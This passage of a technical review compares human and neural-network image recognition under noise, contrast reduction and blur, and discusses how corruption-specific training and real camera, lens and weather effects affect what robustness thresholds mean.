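Shen and colleagues recruited 7,718 participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among the same 16 categories. They gave about 70,000 answers on corrupted pictures and 50,000 on originals. The 14 corruptions included uniform, Gaussian and impulse noise and Gaussian blur, but not contrast reduction.

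The preset levels of ImageNet-C turned out to miss much of the visual range. These are the shares of the bands of Δv that contain at least 20 pictures:

| Corruption | ImageNet-C | Random strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 56.4% | 97.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 43.6% | 87.2% |
| Impulse noise | 38.5% | 64.1% |
| Motion blur | 33.3% | 97.4% |

For Gaussian noise, ImageNet-C has almost no images below Δv = 0.5, so it barely tests the mild noise at which a changed prediction is hardest to justify. This gap can change how models rank. Of two networks trained on pictures restyled as paintings, one did better on ImageNet-C and the other did better over the full range.

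Under Gaussian noise, none of the 21 networks reached an HMRI of 1 for accuracy, though three were more accurate than people when Δv was above 0.85, where little of the picture is left. The gap between networks and people was widest for blur. Median blur replaces each pixel with the median of its surroundings. Over its whole range, a standard ResNet-50 averaged 53% accuracy and had an HMRI of 0.635, which implies a human average of about 84%.

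Shen and colleagues also measured how often an answer stays the same after corruption, whether or not it is right. On this measure, the same three networks matched or beat people at every level of Gaussian noise. But the comparison seems to favour the networks. A network always gives the same label to the same picture, so it scores 100% before any noise is added. No participant saw a picture twice, so Shen and colleagues had to measure human consistency across different people, who sometimes disagree even about the original.

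People coped about equally well with shot, impulse, Gaussian and uniform noise at the same Δv. The same was true of five kinds of blur, but not of motion blur. Most networks did better with uniform than with Gaussian noise, mainly above Δv = 0.8. A single human curve may therefore be enough for all these kinds of noise, but each network needs to be tested on each kind separately. However, the groups are based on overlapping confidence intervals, and roughly 5,000 human answers per corruption may be too few to reveal small differences.

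No network matched people here, although several had done so under uniform noise in 2021, and the reason is unclear. The two studies used different networks and different observers. The low contrast of the 2021 noise pictures may also have contributed, since it reduced people's accuracy even before noise was added. Both results are limited to the pictures and viewing conditions tested, so neither shows how people and networks compare under noise in general.

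### Using human accuracy as the scale

Equal values of Δv are still not equally hard for people, whose accuracy starts to drop at different points for noise and for blur. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, therefore used human accuracy itself as the scale. They converted each accuracy p to ln(p/(1 − p)) and computed

score = (mean on corrupted pictures − mean on originals) / standard deviation on originals.

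If people average 95% accuracy on the original images and 80% under some blur, the log-odds are 2.94 and 1.39. Subtracting the first from the second and dividing by a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a score of −3.1. A noise level with the same score is equally hard for people, so a tester can compare the two levels to see whether blur or noise reduces a network's accuracy more.

Xu and colleagues applied this to 65 combinations of corruption and strength from the 2021 human data. They sorted the combinations into four groups by difficulty and excluded the hardest group because people were only guessing there. A tester using a probe could likewise ignore prediction changes that occur only at strengths where people are guessing.

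People were often still better than the models under strong blur. Under strong blur or uniform noise, convolutional networks made mistakes that had almost nothing in common with human ones. CLIP and BLIP, which learn from pictures with captions, made the most human-like mistakes overall, though people still agreed with each other far more than with these models. Only four observers saw each combination, so the human measurements are rather coarse.

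### Multimodal models in 2025 and 2026

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that noise and blur no longer test how a model handles unfamiliar images, because the web pictures used for training already contain both. They designed six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a picture from small tiles of other pictures, and tested 19 people in 11,400 trials, with 2.5 seconds to look at each picture. They also tested 58 vision models and, on a subset of the pictures, the chatbots GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

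The best model matched or beat the best person on most of the distortions, but people beat every model on the strongest version of a distortion that redraws the picture as bent vertical lines. Taking the best of 58 models and the best of 19 people for each condition favours the models somewhat. Error consistency between people and models ranged from 0 to 0.4. At those levels, if a model and a person were each right on 80% of pictures, the model would still fail on 10–16% of all pictures while the person recognised them.

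Newer multimodal models have outscored people on some other visual tasks. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a test of how viewers group visual elements, people scored 0.72 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.84. *DistortBench* (2026) tested people and models on naming the distortion in a picture. Three annotators, voting together, identified Gaussian blur in all seven cases but white noise in only six of 16. Recognising a distortion is a different skill from recognising an object through it, so these scores cannot replace a human threshold for object recognition.

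A prediction that never changes is also harder to interpret when the model is multimodal. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) blurred pictures until the outlines of objects were indistinguishable. On questions about whether an object was present, overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8%, but many answers never changed, and 93.3% of those were right. These unchanged answers would count as infinite thresholds, as would MedGemma's correct answers about blacked-out radiology images, although a person could no longer see the object.

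By 2021 the best networks had overtaken people on low contrast, at least for images shown briefly. The two large comparisons gave conflicting results for noise. People were ahead on blur in 2021, 2024 and 2026, but the 2026 comparison used older models such as CLIP. No published test seems to have measured human thresholds for noise, contrast and blur alongside those of the multimodal models of late 2026. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon on blurred and noisy pictures, but its aim was to find out when a model relies on a picture over its own expectations. Those models may well have caught up with people on blur too, but this has not yet been measured.

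### Differences in experience, viewing time and task

People may do better in these comparisons only because of practice, since they have spent their lives looking through rain, fog and dirty windows, while an ImageNet network has learned mostly from clear photographs. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022) tested this in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* with 146 children aged 4 to 15, using salt-and-pepper noise on up to 35% of pixels and a second distortion. Children aged four to six already did better than networks trained on ImageNet, although the researchers estimated that the children had needed relatively little visual experience.

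The children's results are good evidence that practice does not fully explain the human lead. However, to avoid discouraging the children, the researchers used only pictures that at least two adults had recognised in earlier experiments, which probably widened that lead. The same objection about practice now applies to models trained on the web, which may do well on noise and blur because they have seen so much of both.

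Viewing time is a more serious problem. Most of the networks process a picture in a single pass, without feedback, and the 200-millisecond limit is meant to restrict people to similar processing. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that people might do better with more time. The gain can be small on clear pictures. In *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014), accuracy after 100 milliseconds was already about 92% of that after two seconds. The gain was larger in *Can Deep Learning Recognize Subtle Human Activities?* (2020), where people judged whether someone was doing an activity such as drinking. Their accuracy rose from 72–80% at 50 milliseconds to over 90% at 800. Brief viewing is a fair way to compare how people and networks process pictures. But whether a changed prediction is a fault in practice depends on whether a person with time to look could recognize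 what is in the picture, and the published thresholds probably understate that ability.

The task can also make a gap appear where there is none. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2020) found that a previously reported difference in object recognition disappeared when people and networks were tested under more equal conditions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a typical example of unequal conditions, in which people receive instructions and practice trials but a model gets neither. The 2018 observers practised for about ten minutes before each experiment.

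A classifier and a person may receive different images from the same file. Three of the models in *Believing Is Seeing* receive images shrunk to 224 or 336 pixels, which removes most of the blur or noise applied at full size. Viewing an image from a distance has a similar effect on human eyes. In the 2018 experiments, each pixel covered about 0.7 arcminutes of the observer's view, slightly less than the one arcminute that normal eyesight can resolve, so the eye probably averaged away a little of the noise. Mechanical Turk participants chose their own viewing distance and used uncalibrated screens. Human thresholds should therefore be reported with the viewing distance and image size.

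## What happens when a classifier is trained on the tested corruptions

People may tolerate noise and blur partly because they have had practice with them, and a developer can give a classifier the same practice by corrupting some of its training images. This is a form of data augmentation, in which developers alter training images at random but keep their labels. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes data augmentation as a dominant approach to making classifiers robust to corruption.

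With Gaussian noise, a training step works like this:

1. Take a batch of labelled images and, in many recipes, leave some of them clean.
2. Add a new noise pattern to each of the others and clip the result.
3. Compute the network's loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct labels a low probability.
4. Adjust the network's weights slightly to lower the loss.

The noise patterns never repeat, so the network can't memorize them and has to find features that survive the noise. But those features may survive only that kind of noise. For example, a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise could learn to replace isolated specks with the average of their neighbours, much like the filter that restored the labels of Google's service in 2017. This would raise its salt-and-pepper threshold a great deal, but it would help much less under uniform noise, because the neighbours are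 noisy too.

### Networks that failed on a different noise

Geirhos and colleagues (2018) trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch to sort pictures into 16 categories, with a separate network for each distortion. Each network outperformed human observers on the distortion it was trained on. But the network trained on salt-and-pepper noise was close to chance (6.25%) on uniform noise, and vice versa, although the two kinds of noise look much alike to people.

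Training on more distortions did not solve the problem. Two more networks each learned from eight distortions at once, one without uniform noise and the other without salt-and-pepper noise. Both did well on the distortions they were trained on, but they scored only 11–14% on the noise left out of their training, while a network specialised for that noise scored over 70%. For these networks, the result of a noise test would depend almost entirely on whether the developer had trained them on the same noise.

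### Noise training that helped with other corruptions

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, got much better results from Gaussian noise. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, adding noise with σ = 0.5 to half of each batch. They also tried adversarial noise training, in which a small second network learns the noise distribution that the classifier handles worst. This noise is also independent from pixel to pixel, but it changed the ordinary network's predictions at a median L2 distance of 16, compared with 39 for both Gaussian and uniform noise.

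Rusak and colleagues measured noise thresholds with a line search along a random direction, so their results allow a direct comparison between a higher threshold and better accuracy elsewhere:

| | Ordinary network | Gaussian noise training | Adversarial noise training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 76.1% | 75.9% | 76.0% |
| Median Gaussian noise threshold (L2) | 39.0 | 74.8 | 136.7 |
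| Accuracy on ImageNet-C Gaussian noise | 29% | 58% | 65% |
| Accuracy on the 12 ImageNet-C corruptions other than noise | 42.3% | 47.1% | 47.7% |

Training on Gaussian noise nearly doubled the threshold and raised accuracy on the other corruptions by 4.8 percentage points. Training on adversarial noise nearly doubled the threshold again, but accuracy on the other corruptions rose by only 0.6 points. A noise threshold can therefore increase greatly with almost no improvement on other corruptions.

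Better results on noise can come with worse results on other corruptions. Rusak and colleagues also trained a network with σ drawn at random from the five strengths that ImageNet-C uses, which range from 0.08 to 0.38. It correctly classified 67% of images with Gaussian noise, nine points more than the network trained at σ = 0.5, but only 45.2% of images with other corruptions, about two points fewer.

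### Why the two studies reached different results

Rusak and colleagues point out that the 2018 study used "vastly higher noise severities". Its uniform noise had a half-width of up to 0.9 and was added to pictures reduced to 30% of their contrast. Relative to that contrast, the strongest noise had a standard deviation of 0.9/(√3 × 0.3), or about 1.7. That is more than three times the σ of 0.5 that worked best in 2020, although clipping weakened the noise somewhat.

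The training also differed in starting point and data. The 2018 networks started from random weights and learned from about a fifth of ImageNet, and the noise specialists were never trained on ordinary colour photographs. The 2020 networks started from a good classifier and continued to train on clean images alongside the noisy ones. When Rusak and colleagues tried noise training from scratch, it worked less well.

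The training recipe also seems to matter. Ford and colleagues had trained an InceptionV3 network from scratch, with noise of up to σ = 0.4 on every image, and its accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 38.8% to 42.7%. Rusak and colleagues applied their own recipe to the same type of network at σ = 0.4, and accuracy rose from 41.6% to 49.5%, about twice the gain.

The 2018 and 2020 results do not contradict each other, because the studies used different training recipes, but they support different conclusions about how far noise training can carry over to other corruptions. In 2020, training on Gaussian noise raised accuracy on impulse noise from 24% to 57%, so the 2018 failures do not reflect a general limit. Neither study varied the noise strength, the starting weights and the share of clean images one at a time, so it is unclear which mattered most.

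### The frequency explanation

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) offers an explanation of which corruptions noise training helps with. Any image is a sum of smooth striped patterns, from broad stripes (low frequencies) to fine ones (high frequencies). In photographs, the broad stripes are much stronger than the fine ones. Gaussian noise is equally strong at every frequency, so it hides the fine stripes first. Blur mainly removes fine stripes.

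Contrast reduction weakens all stripes by the same fraction, so most of the change it makes is in the broad ones, which are the strongest. Fog also acts mainly on broad stripes.

A network trained on noise learns to rely less on fine stripes and more on broad ones. It therefore loses less accuracy when blur removes the fine stripes, but it is more vulnerable when fog or low contrast alters the broad ones.

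To test this, Yin and colleagues measured how sensitive each network is to every frequency:

1. Choose one frequency and direction, and build the striped pattern that contains nothing else.
2. Scale the pattern to a fixed L2 length, 4 for CIFAR-10 or 15.7 for ImageNet.
3. Add it to the test images, or subtract it, choosing at random.
4. Record the network's error rate.
5. Repeat for the other frequencies and directions, and plot the error rates as a coloured map with the lowest frequencies in the centre.

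An ordinary CIFAR-10 network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Training on noise greatly reduced the errors at high frequencies but slightly increased them at the very lowest. Adversarial training on worst-case perturbations had the same effect.

Yin and colleagues also trained a network with a filter in front of it that removes fine stripes from every image. If the explanation is right, this filter should produce gains and losses like those of noise training, even though the network never practises on noise. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 images, averaged over five severity levels:

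| Corruption | Ordinary network | Noise training | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 68% | 92% | 74% |
| Gaussian blur | 73% | 79% | 89% |
| Defocus blur | 85% | 84% | 91% |
| Fog | 90% | 72% | 82% |
| Contrast | 82% | 57% | 69% |

The filter did improve accuracy on noise and blur and reduce it on fog and contrast. This is good evidence for the explanation, because the filter acts directly on the frequencies. Noise training affected blur less consistently. It improved accuracy on Gaussian blur but reduced it slightly on defocus blur and from 81% to 77% on motion blur.

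The frequency explanation also fails when the training noise matches the corruption. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same frequencies as fog, and its accuracy on the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%. They suggest that a network learns to ignore fine stripes more easily than broad ones because broad stripes make up most of the picture. Frequency is therefore a fairly good guide to the effects of ordinary noise training, but it does not show how to protect a network against fog or low contrast.

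### Clean images reduce the harm

The losses on fog and contrast are avoidable. In the 2020 experiments, where half of each batch stayed clean, training with Gaussian noise lowered accuracy on fog only from 46% to 44% and left accuracy on contrast at 39%.

In *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026) alternate between training on clean and noisy images. In their main experiments, one pass in five through the training data uses noisy images. They also shrink the noisy updates to 0.4 times the size of recent clean ones, because noise can otherwise cause very large changes to the weights.

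On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, training with occasional Gaussian noise lowered the error on clean images from 25.7% to 24.9% and the error on corruptions other than noise from 47.1% to 43.2%. When Wiemann and colleagues used noise in every pass, the clean error rose to 43.4% and the error on the other corruptions to 51.9%. The average error over all corruptions, including noise, still fell from 52.6% to 50.7%, because the improvement on noise outweighed the losses on the other corruptions.

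The occasional noise did not harm performance on fog or contrast either. For a vision transformer tested on ImageNet-C, the error fell from 70.7% to 67.3% on fog and from 81.8% to 79.3% on contrast. The ResNet-50 improved by less than one point on each. Clean images were therefore probably a large part of the reason for the success in 2020.

### Gains depend on similarity to the training images

Another explanation is that training helps with whatever resembles the practised images. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, describe a transformation t by its average effect on the last hidden layer of an ordinary network, which is a list of numbers f(t). The distance from a training recipe to a corruption is then

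the minimum of ‖f(a) − f̄‖ over 100,000 transformations a sampled from the recipe,

where f̄ is the average of f over random versions of the corruption. Because the formula takes a minimum, one similar transformation is enough to make the distance small.

Mintun and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on each of the 512 possible combinations of nine simple changes to shape and colour. For 12 of the 15 standard corruptions, networks usually made fewer errors when the training changes were more similar to the corruption (the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6). For example, training on pictures overlaid with shifted copies of themselves helped against motion blur, which looks similar.

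Some recipes may do well on ImageNet-C only because the changes they make to training images resemble its corruptions. To check, Mintun and colleagues designed 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least similar to those in ImageNet-C, including sparkles and checkerboards. They set the strengths so that an ordinary ResNet-50 made about as many errors on them as on ImageNet-C. The recipes in the table include Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches, and AugMix, which blends several simple transformations. The adversarial noise network is a version from Rusak and colleagues that can add similar noise to neighbouring pixels.

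| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on new corruptions | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on new corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| Adversarial noise | 48.8% | 53.9% | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |

The three recipes perform almost equally well on ImageNet-C, but Patch Gaussian loses most of its gain on the new corruptions, while AugMix keeps more than half. Even the 3.8-point gain from training with adversarial noise comes mostly from one new corruption that is also a kind of noise, on which the error fell from 68.6% to 35.8%. On the other nine, the error averaged 55.9%, barely below the ordinary network's 56.5%. Five robust networks that do not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent increase in error on the new corruptions, so these corruptions are not simply harder.

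The similarity measure placed that noise far from ImageNet-C, even though Mintun and colleagues consider it conceptually similar to impulse noise. It also predicted errors poorly for brightness changes.

### A few corrupted images are enough

Training on even a very small share of images that resemble a tested corruption can greatly reduce a classifier's error on it. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur, and the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained that noise.

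*The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues, 2026) varied the share of corrupted CIFAR-10 training images from 0% to 100%. Without blurred training images, a ResNet-18 correctly classified about 20% of test images blurred with a width of 2 pixels. When 10–20% of the training images had this blur, accuracy was above 80%. With salt-and-pepper noise at a density of 20%, accuracy rose from about 25% to 91%. Larger shares of corrupted training images improved accuracy little further, and with strong blur they reduced accuracy on sharp images.

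Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues tested each network only on clean images and on the corruption it was trained on, so their results don't show whether the training helps with other corruptions. They do show how little effort a developer needs to raise a blur or noise threshold. Even a small, forgotten part of the training procedure could account for a good result on a probe.

### How to read a threshold

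A tester who knows how a network was trained should check whether the training included the test corruption or anything similar. AutoAugment, a widely used mixture of image transformations, includes both contrast changes and Gaussian blur. If a network trained with it has a high contrast or blur threshold, that is partly because it was trained on those changes. Yin and colleagues removed the contrast and brightness changes from AutoAugment before training, and the network still classified 95% of low-contrast CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 82% for an ordinary network. This result is much better evidence that a training recipe helps with corruptions it doesn't include.

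A commercial service or a model trained on undisclosed web data may have a high noise threshold because it was trained on noisy images or because it is more robust in general, and the threshold alone doesn't show which. Comparing its noise, contrast and blur thresholds with those of an ordinary network can help. If the noise threshold is unusually high and the contrast threshold unusually low, the model was probably trained on noise, although a model also trained on plenty of clean images may not show this pattern. Testing a few unusual corruptions, such as those of Mintun and colleagues, is a better check on general robustness.

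If a developer has trained the classifier on the corruption used in the test, the threshold is still a valid measure of tolerance to that corruption. This may be all that a factory needs if its only problem is a camera with a known amount of blur. But the threshold provides almost no evidence of robustness to anything else. Mintun and colleagues recommend splitting corruptions the way one splits data, using some types to develop the training recipe and dissimilar types for the final test.

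When a network has been trained at a single noise strength, a linear search for the threshold is safer than a binary search. The network trained at σ = 0.5 had a median threshold of 74.8, although its training noise had an average length of about 135 after clipping. It may handle clean images and strong noise better than the strengths in between, where a binary search could miss errors.

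## Whether the tests predict performance on real photographs

The noise, contrast and blur tests imitate camera noise, fog and lens blur, but the real effects differ from the artificial ones in ways that can change which classifier does better. Several studies have therefore compared classifiers' results on synthetic corruptions with their results on real photographs.

### Noise from a real sensor

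A camera sensor converts light into electrons and counts them at each pixel. If a pixel collects N electrons on average, the count varies with a standard deviation of √N. The electronics add read noise, with a standard deviation of r electrons at any brightness. The usual model of camera noise adds the two variances, which gives a total standard deviation of

√(N + r²).

Suppose that a white pixel collects 1,000 electrons and the read noise is 5 electrons. Before saving the picture, the camera applies a tone curve, which brightens the shadows and magnifies their noise. With a typical curve that raises each value to the power 1/2.2, the noise is roughly as follows:

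| Brightness of the scene | Electrons | Noise in electrons | Noise before the tone curve | Noise in the saved picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,000 | 32 | 3.2% of range | 1.5% of range |
| 10% of white | 100 | 11 | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| 1% of white | 10 | 5.9 | 0.6% | 3.3% |

The saved picture has more than twice as much noise in its darkest areas as in its white ones, whereas the Gaussian probe uses the same σ everywhere. ImageNet-C applies the counting formula for shot noise to saved pixel values, so its shot noise is strongest in bright areas. A classifier that has trouble with objects in shadow could therefore do better on either test than on photographs taken at dusk.

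Real noise is also correlated between pixels. Most sensors measure only one colour at each pixel, with red at one pixel in four, and software fills in the missing values from the neighbours. This spreads the noise of each measurement over several pixels, so shrinking the photograph averages out less of it. If the software fills the gaps by simple averaging, shrinking the photograph by averaging each 4 × 4 block into one pixel leaves about 2.2 times as much red noise as it would if the noise were the same size but independent between pixels. Denoising and JPEG compression make the noise more correlated.

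In real photographs, the closest thing to salt-and-pepper noise is the effect of dead or stuck pixels in the camera's sensor. These pixels stay in the same place in every photograph, while the test selects new positions each time it generates noise.

### Lenses blur unevenly

The blur probe spreads every point of light into the same round shape, across the whole picture and in all three colours. Blur from a real lens usually changes shape between the centre and the edge of the frame and differs between colours. Defocus spreads a point into a disk, and other lens faults stretch it into a comet, a cross or a three-cornered star.

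To find out whether the shape matters, Müller, Braun and Keuper (2023), in *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations*, built a benchmark called OpticsBench:

1. Describe a lens fault as a distortion of the light wave passing through a round opening. The distortions come from a standard set of shapes, the Zernike polynomials, which include astigmatism and coma.
2. Use a Fourier transform to compute the spot that the distorted wave produces, separately for red, green and blue.
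3. Adjust the strength of the fault until the spot removes about as much detail as the disk-shaped blur in ImageNet-C at the same severity level.
4. Blur the ImageNet validation photographs with the spot and measure accuracy.

Müller and colleagues tested 70 networks. An ordinary ResNet-50 lost almost 65 percentage points of accuracy under the strongest astigmatism. The loss was 52 points for a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment, which distorts training images by passing them through a deliberately damaged image-processing network. The networks' ranking changed with the shape of the blur, even though the blurs matched in size. The researchers conclude that disk-shaped blur is only a weak proxy for lens faults. Gaussian blur is probably a weak proxy too, since it is also round.

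OpticsBench is still synthetic. It assumes that each small image is a crop from a larger one and applies a single blur kernel across it, so it does not test how blur varies across the frame. Its strongest blurs are also larger than a real lens would produce over a whole picture, although a distant pedestrian only tens of pixels tall may lose as much detail. After training on the benchmark's blurs with 100 ImageNet classes, a ResNeXt-50 gained 21.7 points on OpticsBench and 6.8 on the standard corruptions.

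### Fog and backlight

In fog, light from an object fades with distance and scattered light replaces it. The standard formula is

observed light = t × light from the object + (1 − t) × light from the fog, with t = e^(−kd),

where d is the distance and k the density of the fog. This resembles the contrast probe's formula, with ε = 1 − t and a pale fog colour instead of mid-grey. But the strength now varies within the picture. At k = 0.01 per metre, a car 20 metres away keeps 82% of its contrast and a car 100 metres away keeps 37%. The contrast probe, by contrast, treats everything as if it were at the same distance.

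Backlighting affects a photograph even more unevenly. A camera that sets its exposure for a bright window may give a person in front of the window an eighth of the light needed. With the tone curve used above, the person's pixel values fall to about 39% of their correctly exposed values. They move towards black instead of grey, while the window keeps its contrast.

Standardizing each image by its own mean and standard deviation cancels the test's contrast reduction, but not the effects of fog or backlight, because they change different parts of the picture by different amounts. A classifier that uses this standardization could therefore have a contrast threshold near 1 and still perform poorly on foggy or backlit photographs.

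### Predicting accuracy on newly collected photographs

More accurate networks tend to do better on almost every test. Accuracy under noise and accuracy on new photographs can therefore rise together even if tolerance of noise contributes nothing. To separate the two, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, defined

effective robustness = accuracy on the changed images − accuracy expected from ordinary ImageNet accuracy.

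Effective robustness is a network's accuracy on new photographs minus the accuracy expected from its ImageNet score. The expected accuracy comes from a line fitted to 78 standard networks, with accuracies on a log-odds scale. If networks that score 80% on ImageNet usually score 68% on a new set of photographs, a network that scores 80% on ImageNet and 71% on the new set has an effective robustness of 3 percentage points.

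Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 networks under 213 conditions. For the networks with special training or extra data, they correlated effective robustness under each corruption with effective robustness on unmodified images. The table uses corrupted images kept in memory, without JPEG compression. ImageNetV2 repeats the collection of the ImageNet test set, and ObjectNet shows objects in varied scenes. The last two columns use video. The first of these tests single frames, and the second tests the frame with the worst prediction among about 20 neighbours.

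| Corruption | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | Single video frames | Worst nearby frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | −0.01 | −0.13 | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Impulse noise | −0.06 | −0.10 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Contrast | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.14 | −0.61 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.27 | −0.07 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Average over all corruptions | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

Robustness to noise did not predict robustness on either set of newly collected photographs. The correlations with single video frames are moderate, especially for blur. The high figures for noise in the last column, and the negative one for contrast, are probably due largely to one group of networks. Adversarially trained networks had high effective robustness across neighbouring frames, and Ford and colleagues had found that one such network did well under noise and poorly at low contrast. The robustness across frames was of little practical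 use, because on the worst frames the adversarially trained ResNet-50s were on average 8.5 points less accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50.

The coefficients are also sensitive to how the images are stored. The correlation between blur and ObjectNet was −0.07 when the blurred images were kept in memory and 0.40 when they were stored as JPEGs.

Even a high correlation does not necessarily mean that training on a corruption will help. An earlier study found correlations near 0.95 between accuracy under colour changes and stability across video frames. Taori and colleagues found only 0.1 to 0.5, and they suspect that the earlier study partly measured ordinary accuracy. One of their networks, trained on changes in colour saturation, lost 1 point of accuracy under such changes, while an ordinary network lost 12. Across video frames, the trained network lost 18 points and the ordinary one lost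 19.

These results are good evidence that a noise threshold does not measure robustness in general. They are much weaker evidence about how classifiers perform on noisy or blurry photographs, because the natural test sets contain few of them. Reviewers had removed very blurry sequences from the video sets.

### Real blurry photographs

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, made a more direct comparison for blur. They searched the photo site Flickr for the names of 100 ImageNet classes together with the word "blurry" and collected 1,000 photographs. They then tested ten networks on these and on four kinds of synthetic blur from ImageNet-C. All the networks in this table are ResNet-50s:

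| Training | Error on clean ImageNet | Error on synthetic blur | Error on real blurry photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.9% | 65% | 58.7% |
| Speckle noise | 24.2% | 62% | 56.9% |
| AugMix | 22.5% | 54% | 54.4% |
| DeepAugment | 23.3% | 55% | 54.2% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2% | 45% | 51.7% |
| Adversarial training | 46.2% | 74% | 71.6% |

Across all ten networks, error rates on synthetic and real blur have a rank correlation of about 0.94. The network trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix did best, although it was slightly worse than the ordinary network on clean images, so ordinary accuracy does not explain its result. Synthetic blur therefore predicted fairly well which networks would do better on real blur, but it predicted the size of the improvement poorly. The combined training cut the error by 20 percentage points on synthetic blur and by only 7 on the real photographs.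 With 1,000 photographs, each real error rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the order of the networks in the middle is uncertain.

The same training methods hardly helped with changes unrelated to image quality. In one test, a network trained on pictures of North American shop fronts had an error rate of 27.2% on new ones from the same region and 56.7% on ones from France. AugMix, the best augmentation in that test, lowered the French error rate only to 55.4%.

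Hendrycks and colleagues present their results as contradicting Taori and colleagues. The two groups disagree partly about what counts as transfer. Hendrycks and colleagues treat a gain on one real change, such as blur, as enough to show that synthetic benchmarks can be useful. Taori and colleagues look for a gain beyond what ordinary accuracy explains, and they ask whether it appears on many natural test sets.

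Taori and colleagues also tested the new networks with their own comparison. On ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, toys and other renditions made by Hendrycks and colleagues, a ResNet-50 with the combined training had an effective robustness of 10.2 points. On ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, DeepAugment gave no effective robustness. The two groups' measurements are compatible. Robustness to synthetic corruptions carried over to some natural changes, including real blur, but not to others.

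### Changing the light and the camera settings

Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, used a real camera to create the changes. In a dark room, they displayed 2,000 ImageNet photographs on a screen and photographed each one many times, with the ceiling lamps on or off and with different camera settings. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 images. They then fine-tuned a ResNet-50 in several ways and tested it on the same 200 classes in three datasets:

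| Changes to the training images | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping, resizing and flipping | 85.8% | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| The same with simple colour changes | 85.8% | 51.7% | 50.4% |
| The same with AugMix and DeepAugment added | 85.5% | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| Cropping, resizing and flipping, with half the images taken by the camera | 86.0% | 51.8% | 55.8% |

Adding AugMix and DeepAugment raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by 5.7 points but lowered it on the camera images by 1.3. Among the versions trained without camera images, the most accurate on ImageNet-C was the least accurate on the camera images. Training on camera images improved accuracy slightly on ImageNet-C and much more on the camera images.

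In the same study, however, a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix and DeepAugment on a larger version of ImageNet scored 61.4% on the manually exposed images, compared with 50.2% for the ordinary network. The larger dataset may explain some or all of this gain, so the study does not establish whether the two methods help with camera changes.

ImageNet-ES is mainly a test of exposure. In its test set, the longest shutter time is 250 times the shortest, the highest ISO setting is 64 times the lowest, and the widest aperture admits about 10 times as much light as the narrowest. If the sensor had no upper limit, the brightest combination of settings would give an image about 160,000 times as bright as the darkest. Many of the images must be almost black or almost white, and adding noise or blur to a photograph does not produce images like these.

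Camera settings could matter more than the choice of network. The ordinary ResNet-50 scored 32.2% with automatic exposure and 80.1% with the best manual settings. EfficientNet-B0, a small network, scored 83.8% with the best settings, while OpenCLIP-h, which has about 120 times as many parameters, scored 79.1% with automatic exposure. The figures for the best settings are somewhat optimistic because Baek and colleagues chose those settings using accuracy on the test images.

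A glowing screen also reacts to room light differently from a solid object. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) introduced a second dataset, ImageNet-ES-Diverse, with 192,000 photographs of subjects that give off no light. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), these subjects are printed pictures under six lighting conditions. This makes the lighting more realistic, although a flat print still casts no shadows of its own.

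### Real fog, snow and darkness

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) compared synthetic corruptions with real bad weather in driving scenes. They tested segmentation models, which label every pixel as road, car, person and so on. All the models had trained on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs taken in ordinary weather. The researchers applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions to Cityscapes images at severity 3 and compared the models' scores on these images with those on ACDC, a set of street photographs taken in fog, rain or snow, or at night.

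| Synthetic test | Real test | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | All ACDC conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
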